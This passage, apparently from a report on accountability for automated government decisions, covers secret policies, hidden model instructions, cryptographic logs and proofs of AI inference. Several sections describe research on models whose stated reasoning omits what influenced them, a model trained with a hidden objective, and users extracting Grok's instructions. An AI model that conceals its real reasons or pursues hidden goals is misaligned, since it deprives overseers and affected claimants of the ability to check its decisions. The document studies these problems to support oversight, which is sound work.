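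| Program code that a supplier or agency keeps secret | Its owner, and anyone a court admits | Reading the code |
| Instructions given to a language model | Whoever wrote them or runs the system | Reading the instructions and the logs |
| The model's learned parameters | People who can run the model | Testing it on many invented cases |
| Behind a stated reason that did not decide the case | People who can check the reason against other evidence | Internal correspondence, or running the case again with one fact changed |

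### Policies that nobody published

Governments kept rules secret long before they had AI. From 2006 to 2008, the British Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners who had served their sentences and were awaiting deportation, while its officials followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that detention under the secret policy was unlawful, but awarded the two men who had sued only £1 each because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them anyway.

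The caseworkers in *Lumba* had to know about the secret policy to apply it. When an automated system applies a secret policy, fewer people need to know about it. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, linked records from municipalities and from tax, benefit and immigration authorities, including data on work, fines, property and housing. It then produced "risk reports" on people flagged as worth investigating for fraud. Most of the SyRI projects launched under a 2014 law targeted particular neighbourhoods. The authorities did not notify the people who were flagged, who could find out only by asking.

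A group of civil society organisations and two citizens sued and won. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court held that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and violated the right to private life, and it declared that the legislation had no binding effect. The government had neither published the risk model and its indicators nor shown them to the court, so the judges could not check its claim that the program merely compared existing records.

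The court objected that the law gave people too little insight into the SyRI model and offered no other safeguard to make up for this. It did not require the government to publish every indicator. It also did not find that SyRI had flagged the wrong people, and it could hardly have done so without seeing the model.

### Code that someone owns

Secrecy about code often begins when an agency buys it. Commercial licences frequently leave the supplier in control of a model's design and training data, as The Regulatory Review points out. Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes a conflict in American law. Agencies that make regulations must explain how they reached their decisions. But government purchasing rules favour quick commercial deals, often without a thorough check of how the product works, so an agency can buy a system it cannot explain.

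Teachers in Houston faced this problem in the 2010s, when their school district used a software company's scores to decide whom to dismiss. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so the teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, and the district later settled. The judge reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy is to stop the public body from using it for such decisions rather than to make the company reveal it. This seems sensible, because a supplier's right to keep its method secret does not include a right to have a government use that method to rule people.

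Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a transparency foundation, had asked for the source code in 2018 after finding signs that the program refused people who were entitled to the discount. The government was willing to release technical documents but not the code, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed with it. The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code, holding that neither ground justified a complete refusal. It also gave weight to the public's interest in checking a program that decides on social benefits.

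BOSCO applies fixed conditions, which someone can see by reading its code. A court order to disclose the code would reveal much less about a system built on a language model, because that code may do little more than pass each case to the model and record the reply. To find the rule in force, the court would also have to order disclosure of the model's instructions and give somebody access to the model.

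European law gives the individual a narrower right. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company that ran the check had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A formula alone was not enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh her interests against the company's. A supplier can therefore still keep some information from the public, but it can't decide alone what to withhold.

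### Instructions to the model

Justin Fox asked ChatGPT whether each humanities grant related "at all" to DEI. That question was in effect the rule, but no statute contained it, and the scholars who lost money had no way of knowing about it. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes the termination notices as materially identical, so a recipient could not learn from the letter what ChatGPT had written about her project. Some recipients had already made plans that depended on the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a temple theft, said her grant required her to take a year's leave from her university.

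The scholars filed the documents that revealed the question with their motion of 6 March 2026, eleven months after the letters went out, according to ASALH's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). People who lose a few hundred dollars in benefits are much less likely to sue and obtain the files.

Instructions to staff can bias the result as much as instructions to the model. In 2025 DOGE offered the US housing department SweetREX, a tool built mainly on Google's Gemini that recommends whether to keep or delete each regulation. Documents described in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* instructed staff to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case" and to write down their reasons if they disagreed. The advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained the documents after suing that department and another for ignoring requests about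 AI dating back to March 2025. The documents do not show whether the department has repealed anything on the tool's advice. A source familiar with them said that nobody can tell from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules.

Outsiders occasionally get a model to reveal its instructions. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok got it to display an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. This method is unreliable because a model may refuse to repeat its instructions or make some up. But instructions are usually short and in plain language, so an agency could publish them more easily than any other part of the system. Published instructions could still leave important terms for the model to interpret, as Fox's question left ChatGPT to decide what DEI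 meant.

### Rules that nobody wrote

If the rule is in the learned parameters, even the agency's own engineers may not know it. They can look for it by testing, and in a simple case this works very well. Suppose the model has a cut-off at some whole number up to 1,500. A tester tries an income of 750, then 375 or 1,125 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. The number of tests needed is

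log₂(1,501) ≈ 10.6

so eleven invented cases are enough to find the cut-off exactly, provided the model answers consistently.

Testers have to guess which facts might matter, because this method shows only the effects of the facts they vary. A tester who changes only the income will not discover that the model's decisions are harsher when the case notes mention a lodger. If the decision could depend on any combination of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^20 combinations, or more than a million, though testers don't have to try them all.

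Rotterdam gave journalists an unusual chance to do this. Until 2021, the city ranked welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, using a model trained on its past investigations. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person. The city then gave the model itself to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. Lighthouse and the magazine *Wired* ran invented people through it and reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Apparently no official had decided that mothers deserved more suspicion, so a request for the city's written policy would not have revealed these effects.

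Whether investigators can find a hidden rule depends a good deal on the kind of access they have. In an experiment at Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. One exercise with one model does not show that questioning always fails, but a claimants' association would normally have the same access as the fourth team, or less.

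France has addressed this problem by limiting which algorithms agencies may use. Its Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an agency that bases an individual decision solely on an algorithm must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked. The agency therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This prohibition may not cover a language model with fixed parameters, because it does not revise its rules while in use. The duty to explain in detail is harder to avoid, and probably no agency could meet it today for a decision that a language model made alone.

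### Reasons that did not decide the case

An agency can publish its rules, give a reason for every decision and still conceal why it acted. American courts call a false official reason a *pretext*. The leading recent case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after he took office. His staff had looked for a department that would request it, and the Justice Department had agreed only after he contacted the attorney general.

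The Supreme Court thought that the evidence before Ross could have supported asking the question, but it voted five to four to send the decision back because the stated reason seemed "contrived". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must give reasons so that judges and the public can examine genuine justifications, and that accepting invented ones would defeat that purpose. The administration then dropped the question. Courts rarely look behind an official's stated reason. In this case, the challengers had obtained some 12,000 pages beyond the department's original file.

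The Regulatory Review compares pretext with the explanations of AI models, because in both the stated reason may differ from the actual one. The comparison is useful, though a model need not intend to deceive anyone. A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely continuation to the text so far. When the benefit system has to give reasons for refusing a claim, it therefore produces a plausible explanation for a refusal. Training rewards explanations that people find convincing, which does not ensure that they match the calculation that produced the refusal.

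In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, even when it was wrong, and gave reasons drawn from the content of the question. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the pattern, and only one mentioned it.

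Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which ought to help, since the reasoning can influence the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions and looking for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

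Both models are now well out of date, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a more reassuring result later in 2025. When a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it to use it, the written reasoning nearly always revealed it. This makes sense, because a model that needs to write out its steps can't easily leave out the important ones. Comparing an income with a limit requires no such steps, so routine benefit decisions are among those where the written reasoning offers the least assurance. Newer models may not solve the problem, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

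People are also bad at explaining themselves. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. So a caseworker's explanation may not show why she made a decision. Courts have long dealt with this by reviewing the procedure an agency follows rather than its officials' thinking. The Regulatory Review doubts that this will work for AI, because with human officials other safeguards support this approach, such as oaths of office and legal protection for those who report wrongdoing.

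One advantage of a model over a caseworker is that an examiner can give it the same case again. If the letter gives income as the reason, the examiner can lower the income to 1,300 and see whether the claimant keeps her benefit. If the decision changes only when the examiner deletes a remark about a lodger, the letter gave the wrong reason. The agency has to keep the exact version of the model and everything the model received with the case, or the examiner will be testing a different decision. An agency should treat a ruling system's explanation as a claim to test, and should not offer it to a court as evidence of why the system decided as it did.

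### Finding out whether an agency used AI

None of these methods helps if nobody outside the agency knows that AI was involved. Student Defense, an American group that litigates for students, has spent more than a year trying to find out whether the US Department of Education used AI in making regulations. Its *Complaint* (2025) says that in July 2025 the group requested records of any such AI, including contracts, staff training materials and system settings. The department acknowledged the request and passed it to the relevant offices but sent nothing further. The group sued on 2 October. It had already sued in September about comments on student loan forgiveness, according to its *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking*.

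It went back to court on 4 June 2026 over five newer requests. Two concerned AI in rulemaking, and three concerned the office that must by law try to resolve borrowers' complaints. Federal agencies have 20 working days to respond to such requests, but Student Defense (2026) said that the department had not responded after about three months. The department may not have used AI to read comments or answer complaints, and the suits are not evidence that it did, but borrowers who have complained still cannot tell whether a person read their letters.

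For proposed regulations, a quicker route may be to ask about AI in public comments, as Ascher suggests in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*. He recommends asking which product the agency used, what the prompts and outputs were, and how staff used and checked the outputs. Courts already expect an agency to disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule. Ascher accepts that current law may not require disclosure of every use of AI. But an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to legal arguments for disclosure, and if it ignores them, opponents can raise that in court.

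A general duty to disclose AI use would be better than making each group ask. It should apply when AI output influences the content of a rule or a decision about a person, and the disclosure should include the instructions given to the AI. A duty to report every use would produce thousands of notices about minor uses such as spell-checking, and readers would miss the few that mattered.

### Public registers of algorithms

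Several governments now publish lists of the algorithms they use. A 2022 American law requires federal agencies to keep public inventories of their AI uses. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 20 agencies' inventories and found that only five were comprehensive, while the other 15 had gaps or errors. Keeping the inventories complete has become harder since then, because federal use of AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024 and use of generative AI grew ninefold.

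The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Two years later its Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they had, counted 433 systems, and found only 5 percent of them in the register. Registration was voluntary at the time. In Britain it has been compulsory for central government departments since early 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 entries in January 2025. Some departments may have had little to register, because the British requirement covers only tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them. Without an independent count like the Dutch one, nobody could say how many entries were missing.

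These figures are from 2023 to early 2025, and the registers may have grown since. Even a complete register would leave much of the problem unsolved, because an entry usually describes what a tool is for, what data it uses and who supplied it. "AI assistance in reviewing grants" would have accurately described Fox's work at the humanities agency without disclosing his question. An entry also doesn't prove that the agency is running the program described, though cryptographic records can help with that.

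Registers would probably be more complete if agencies lost something by leaving a system out. Under American law, an agency that fails to publish a rule that belongs in the Federal Register generally may not use that rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. A legislature could extend this principle to algorithms, so that an agency could not cut a benefit based on an unregistered system.

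### Whether publication helps people cheat

Governments often reply that people will game any rule they can read. The Dutch government argued this in the SyRI case, saying that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew the indicators. The argument is fair for some indicators. In a 2005 Dutch project called Waterproof, officials in 65 municipalities used water consumption to check the living situations that welfare recipients had declared. Someone who falsely claimed to live in an empty flat could have left a tap running if they knew about the check.

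But water consumption was used to detect false claims, not to determine who was entitled to welfare. A claimant who turns down an extra shift to stay under the 1,500 limit is also responding to a rule she has read, and she does nothing wrong. If the government dislikes the result, it can change the limit or reduce the benefit gradually as income rises. Keeping the limit secret would only stop honest people from planning. The same is true of the hidden margin of 50 and the method for counting early wages, since both help determine who gets paid.

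The agency can publish the rules on entitlement and show its detection methods under seal to a court or an auditor with a duty of secrecy. The Hague ruling seems to leave room for this, because the court accepted that other safeguards might make up for what the public could not see. In that case, the Dutch government had not shown its risk model even to the judges.

The drawback of sealed review is that auditors do not know everything that claimants know. A claimant whose water use was low because she spent the winter with her sick mother could explain this only if she knew that officials were looking at water use. The agency should at least tell her what triggered an investigation before acting on it. If the system stops payments as soon as consumption falls below some level, that level is a condition for receiving the benefit rather than just a clue for investigators, and the agency should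 publish it with the other conditions.

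## Records and proofs that expose unauthorised changes

Suppose an oversight body approves version 12 of the benefit system, and the agency lists it in a public register. In December somebody swaps in a version with a lower income limit, and in January they put version 12 back. An auditor who visits in February finds the approved program installed and has no obvious reason to connect it with several thousand stopped payments.

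American elections have had a milder form of this problem. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) notes that many places require voting software to be certified before polling stations may use it, but that officials have often used newer, uncertified versions to get a feature or a bug fix. The article proposes exposing such changes with cryptography, which can let outsiders check a record without trusting the people who keep it.

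### Hashes and commitments

A *hash function* is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number, called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing 1,500 to 1,450 in a long program gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the agency publishes the hash of version 12, anyone who later obtains a copy of the installed program can hash it and see whether it is version 12.

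A plain hash does not protect a short secret. If the agency hashed only its income limit, a whole number from 0 to 1,500, an outsider could hash all 1,501 possibilities and see which one matched. A *commitment* prevents this. In its simplest form, the agency adds a long random number *k* to the content *m* before hashing:

*c* = H(*k*, *m*)

The agency publishes the commitment *c* and keeps the key *k* and the rule *m* secret. To open the commitment, it reveals both, and anyone can recompute *c* and check it against the published value. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed envelope whose contents outsiders cannot read and the agency cannot replace. Printing *c* in an official gazette also fixes the date, so the agency can show that it settled the rule before it saw the cases. Without this evidence, a corrupt tax office could choose its targets first and then write an audit rule to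 fit them.

If the ruling system uses a language model, the commitment has to cover everything that shapes its decisions, including the code, the instructions, the model's parameters and any stored memory. If it leaves out the instructions, somebody can delete the sentence about four-weekly pay without changing the hash. An agency that rents its model may not have the parameters, in which case the supplier has to commit to them.

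The agency might also refuse to open a commitment, or claim to have lost *k*. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish the agency and presume that the contents are unfavourable to it, much as American courts can when a party destroys electronic evidence. Making the agency deposit *k* and *m* with a court at the start would be simpler.

### The append-only log

The agency can protect its decisions as well as its rule by entering them in a log built as a *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Take a log of four decisions with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

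*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*root* = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The root depends on all four decisions. If somebody alters the third one, *h*₃ changes, which changes *h*₃₄ and then the root. A claimant whose case is the third decision needs only *h*₄ and *h*₁₂ to check that it is in the log. She hashes her record to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄, combines the result with *h*₁₂, and compares the answer with the published root. She never sees the other three decisions. Each entry should be a commitment with its own random number, so that she can't guess the other decisions from their hashes.

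Every doubling of the log adds one hash to her check. A log of 1,048,576 decisions, or 2^20, therefore requires 20 hashes:

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

At 20,000 decisions a day, the benefit system would fill such a log in about 52 days. Even with a billion decisions in the log, the proof would be under a kilobyte.

The tree also lets people check that the operator has only added entries. When the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is made by hashing the old root with a second hash that covers entries five to eight. Anyone who kept the old root can use that second hash to confirm that the first four entries are the same and in the same order. For less regular log sizes, the check takes a few more hashes.

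The log should include changes to the system as well as its decisions. The agency would enter a commitment to each new version before using it, and each decision's entry would identify the version used. After the December swap, the log would either show an unapproved version or attribute the decisions to version 12, and rerunning the cases on version 12 would give different results.

### Why the log needs witnesses

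An operator can defeat all these checks by keeping two logs. The claimant sees one that contains her December decision, and the audit office sees one that omits it. Both logs have valid roots, so the claimant and the audit office can detect the fraud only by comparing the roots.

Public logs of this kind are already in use on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches that the site is genuine. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs in which website owners can look for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google found that the security company Symantec had issued certificates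 for Google's address without permission.

Anyone who submits a certificate to a log gets a signed timestamp, which serves as a receipt. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, explains that anyone who has seen the receipt can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log cannot supply it, that is evidence that the log is not working correctly. The main browsers reject certificates that lack receipts from more than one log, so a certificate authority gains nothing by skipping the logs. A benefit law could work the same way, by requiring the treasury to keep paying a claimant until the agency produced a receipt for the decision to stop.

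Receipts do not by themselves prevent an operator from keeping two logs. A *witness* is an independent body that remembers the last root it saw, checks that each new root extends it, and only then countersigns. Suppose claimants accept a root only if *k* of *n* witnesses have signed it. An operator with two conflicting logs needs *k* signatures for each, so the number of witnesses who must have signed both is at least

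2*k* − *n*

An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions of the log. If five of seven witnesses must sign, the operator can get both versions approved only if at least three witnesses cheat. If only three must sign, no witness has to cheat, because the operator could show one version to three witnesses and the other to three more. But requiring five signatures also means that three witnesses could stop the log by being offline or refusing to sign. Certificate Transparency has relied more on multiple logs and outside monitors than on formal countersigning, so it is a better precedent for the log than for the witnesses.

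### Proving a decision without showing the rule

An unaltered log entry may still record a decision that broke the rule. If the rule is public and its program gives repeatable results, the claimant can run the program on her own data and compare the result with the decision she received. This is the easiest check, and another reason to publish the rules on entitlement. It does not work for confidential fraud indicators, or for a journalist who wants to check decisions based on other people's private records.

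For those cases, Kroll and colleagues propose adding *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind man. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. A woman who sees colour tells him each time whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he hasn't learned which is red.

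To prove a decision, the agency publishes commitments to the rule, the claimant's data and the result, then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed result. It first writes the whole calculation as a long list of simple equations and commits to every intermediate value. The checker does not repeat the calculation. The proof system combines the equations into polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the agency has falsified a step, a point chosen at random from *p* possibilities exposes it with probability of at least

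1 − *d*/*p*

Proof systems make *p* so large that the chance of escaping detection is negligible. Random masking keeps the tested values secret. A hash of the proof so far can supply the random points, so the agency can publish one proof that anybody can check later.

Kroll and colleagues apply this to the American diversity visa lottery, which grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw. Programming errors and poor management led the government to announce wrong results for the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners may face reprisals from people who think the visas were a reward for collaborating with American agencies. The State Department cannot simply publish the applications, because they are private.

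Under the proposal, the department would commit to its program and to all the applications. The program would derive its random numbers from a single *seed*, a short random value produced partly at a public ceremony or by outside organisations. The department would then publish a proof that the program, applications and seed produce the announced winners. The article outlines this design without a full technical analysis. The lottery suits the method well because its rule is fixed in statute and easy to write as code.

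### What the proofs cost

Checking whether an income exceeds a limit is a tiny calculation, so proving it takes little computation, but a language model performs billions of multiplications for each *token*, the word or part of a word it reads or writes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects figures for earlier proof systems, including *zkGPT*, which Qu, Sun and colleagues built for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) and FlashProve, a research prototype from Anthropic.

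| System | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One graphics processor | 0.39 seconds |
| zkGPT (2025) | About 0.1 billion | Server without a graphics processor | 0.68 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | One graphics processor | 0.023 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion work on each token | One graphics processor | 0.009 seconds |

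Xia and colleagues warn that figures like these come from different hardware and security levels, so the comparison is rough. But those differences can't easily explain such a large improvement.

Proving still costs far more than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software needs for the same tokens. FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Whether that is too much depends on the use. Solberg puts the cost of proving a request of 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, at 6.4 cents. For the benefit system's 20,000 daily decisions, that comes to

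20,000 × $0.064 = $1,280 a day

The work would keep 22 graphics processors busy. A welfare agency could afford this, since it is about what a handful of officials cost.

Each Sable proof for a request of that length also takes up about 135 megabytes, so the agency would produce nearly three terabytes of proofs a day. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret model's parameters. The benefit system would issue more than that in a day. The method therefore suits an openly available model and an auditor who may see the case files.

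FlashProve hides the parameters, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. But Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time. That is perhaps 750 words, too few for most case files and the guidance that applies to them. By default, a proof also covers just one generated token, which might be enough for "pay" or "stop" but would leave the letter's reasons unproven. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match. Experts would therefore have to examine the checking software before a court relied on it.

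Checks that need less computation give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those along a path through the network. In the same comparison, a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds. Checking one path can miss a change elsewhere, though an agency that cheats on many decisions would risk exposure each time. Special processors can also attest to which program they ran, with little extra computation, but people have to trust the manufacturer.

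### Models that do not repeat their answers

A proof covers an exact calculation, but language models usually run on approximate ones. Computers store fractions with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

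Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are handling, which slightly changes the rounding. When "pay" and "stop" are almost tied as a model's next word, this can change which one it picks, and every later word depends on that choice. This is probably part of the reason why Blair-Stanek and Van Durme got different answers to the same legal question with randomness set to its minimum. An honest agency may therefore fail to reproduce its own decision, which lets a dishonest agency blame rounding when its decisions can't be reproduced.

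If an agency runs its model with a fixed order of operations, which is somewhat slower, an auditor with the same model, software and type of processor can rerun a decision and expect an identical result. If the auditor's equipment differs, an approximate fingerprint of the original run may be enough. *TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint that tolerates differences in hardware and takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, but the checker needs a copy of the model.

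Sable and FlashProve avoid rounding differences by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which can behave differently from the original. Solberg found that the two versions ranked the same next token first at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored less than two percentage points below the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The gap looks larger over whole replies. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model from beginning to end. An agency would therefore have to test, approve and run the whole-number version, because proofs about it would not cover the ordinary model.

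*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal, keeps the ordinary model and proves random samples of its work, allowing for rounding. Its guarantee is looser, because at the default setting a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Even 10 percent would be too loose for a benefit decision, because changing one word could turn "pay" into "stop".

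### Valid proofs of wrong decisions

With a log, witnesses and a full proof for each entry, an outsider can confirm that the agency fixed its rule before it decided the cases, applied that rule to every logged case, and has not edited or reordered the entries since. These checks would expose the December swap, but not a bad rule that the agency had used from the start. If the agency had committed to the hidden cut-off of 1,450, it could produce a valid proof for the claimant who lost her benefit at 1,470. Someone still has to open the commitment and compare the program with the statute, a task Kroll and colleagues leave to an oversight body. In Danielle Johnson's case, the Universal Credit computer followed the regulations as the Court of Appeal understood them, so proofs would have confirmed each of her reduced awards.

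Kroll and colleagues suggest that proofs could also test a rule's properties, such as whether a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. This test would catch a program that uses gender directly, but it could miss one that relies on part-time work or another fact that differs between men and women. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to their article, argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. Rotterdam's fraud model, which learned from the city's past investigations, seems a good example of this.

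A system can also produce a valid proof from false inputs. If an employer reports January's wage twice, the system can prove that it correctly applied the rule to the wrong income. A digital signature from the employer would help to assign responsibility by showing who supplied the figure, but it wouldn't correct the error.

Missing decisions are harder to detect than altered ones, because the agency can decide a case without logging it. Receipts help if claimants know to expect them. Comparing the log with the treasury's accounts also helps. If the treasury stopped 9,000 payments in December and the log contains only 8,400 decisions to stop them, 600 decisions are missing. This comparison would not reveal an application that the agency ignored, because there was never a payment to stop. A log can also contain invented entries. Kroll and colleagues note that a lottery operator could add fictitious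 applicants and give their winning places to anyone it chose.

### Who runs the log and holds the keys

The operator signs each root with a secret key, and whoever controls that key can sign a false root. The agency that makes the decisions should therefore not run the log. An audit office could run it, with a court, a claimants' association, an opposition party and a foreign university among the witnesses. Like the holders of the keys for installing new code, the witnesses should not all answer to one minister, and the AI system should hold none of the keys. The system also should not write its own log entries, because it could record one decision and carry out another. Instead, the log's operator should control a separate program that copies each case as it enters the system and each decision as it comes out.

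Few claimants will calculate a hash themselves, but advice centres could do it for them with a simple program. Even a few checks may deter an agency that cannot predict which decisions they will cover. Auditors can also use the same log to draw samples.

Estonia already protects government data in a similar way. It began testing hash-based records after a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 and has used them since 2012 in state registers, including those for health and legislation. The technology comes from the Estonian company Guardtime, which combines hashes from many records into trees and periodically prints a summary hash in newspapers. This is a crude but effective safeguard, because nobody can recall and alter every printed copy. The records can show that someone changed an entry afterwards, but they were not designed to prove that an official or a program followed the right rule when making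 it.

The EU's logging duty is broader but does not require this kind of protection. Article 12 of the AI Act, which will apply to benefit systems from December 2027, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works in use. Article 12 does not mention hashes or witnesses, so an agency could apparently comply with an ordinary file that its own administrators can edit. The Act's general cybersecurity requirements might lead some providers to protect their records better.

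Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. That minimum is short for someone who wants to challenge a decision. The Court of Appeal ruled on Johnson's double wages about two years after they began to cost her money. An agency could keep the 32-byte hashes for decades at almost no cost, but they would be little use to her once it had deleted the records they were computed from.

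## Enforcement carried out by the system itself

If a benefit system wrongly stops a payment, someone may be able to use a log to prove the error two years later, but the claimant needed the money that week. The harm from a wrong decision depends partly on how soon it takes effect and whether anyone can stop it before then.

Enforcement consists of detection, decision and execution. In a welfare office, a data check might flag a claimant who received two wages in December. A caseworker would decide whether the claimant was over the income limit, and a payments clerk would stop the transfer. The clerk has no say over what counts as income, but she might notice that she had stopped 300 payments that morning instead of the usual 20, and ask a colleague why. If one system carries out all three steps, nobody is there to notice such an increase.

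A system that handles permits can enforce a rule by doing nothing. A permit with an expiry date lapses unless it is renewed, so a system that fails to process renewals takes permits away. For a foreign worker, an unprocessed renewal can have the same effect as a refusal, except that there is no decision to appeal.

### Rules that people cannot break

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people much as law does, which he summed up as "code is law". Drivers can disobey a speed limit and risk a fine, but a speed bump slows them down whether or not they know the law. Software can constrain people in the same way. Copy protection, for example, can stop someone from copying a passage that copyright law allows them to copy.

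Suppose a street trader's permit expires at midnight while her renewal waits in a queue. Under an ordinary rule, she can open her stall the next morning, and an inspector may fine her, warn her or accept the receipt for her application. But if her card reader checks the permit register before every sale, she cannot serve her first customer. She loses both the inspector's discretion and the few days in which the office might have renewed her permit before any harm was done.

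The street trader also loses the chance to be prosecuted, which has sometimes given people a way to overturn a law. Connecticut hardly ever enforced its nineteenth-century ban on using contraceptives. In 1961 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the ban, mainly because the people who brought it faced no real threat of prosecution. Later that year Estelle Griswold opened a birth control clinic in New Haven. Police arrested her and a court fined her $100. She appealed, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban. If software had made the ban impossible to break, Griswold would have had no conviction to appeal. The street trader could still sue over her card reader, but she would have to start the case herself and go without income while it lasted.

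Preventing a breach can still be kinder than punishing one. Inspectors use their discretion unevenly, giving some traders more warnings than others. A benefit system that gets wage figures directly from employers' records also spares claimants the risk of misreporting them, whereas Michigan automated the punishment for misreporting.

### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud, decide that they had committed it and collect money from them. State officials said the system was saving money and catching fraud, according to Michigan Public (2015), while critics said its mistakes were ruining lives.

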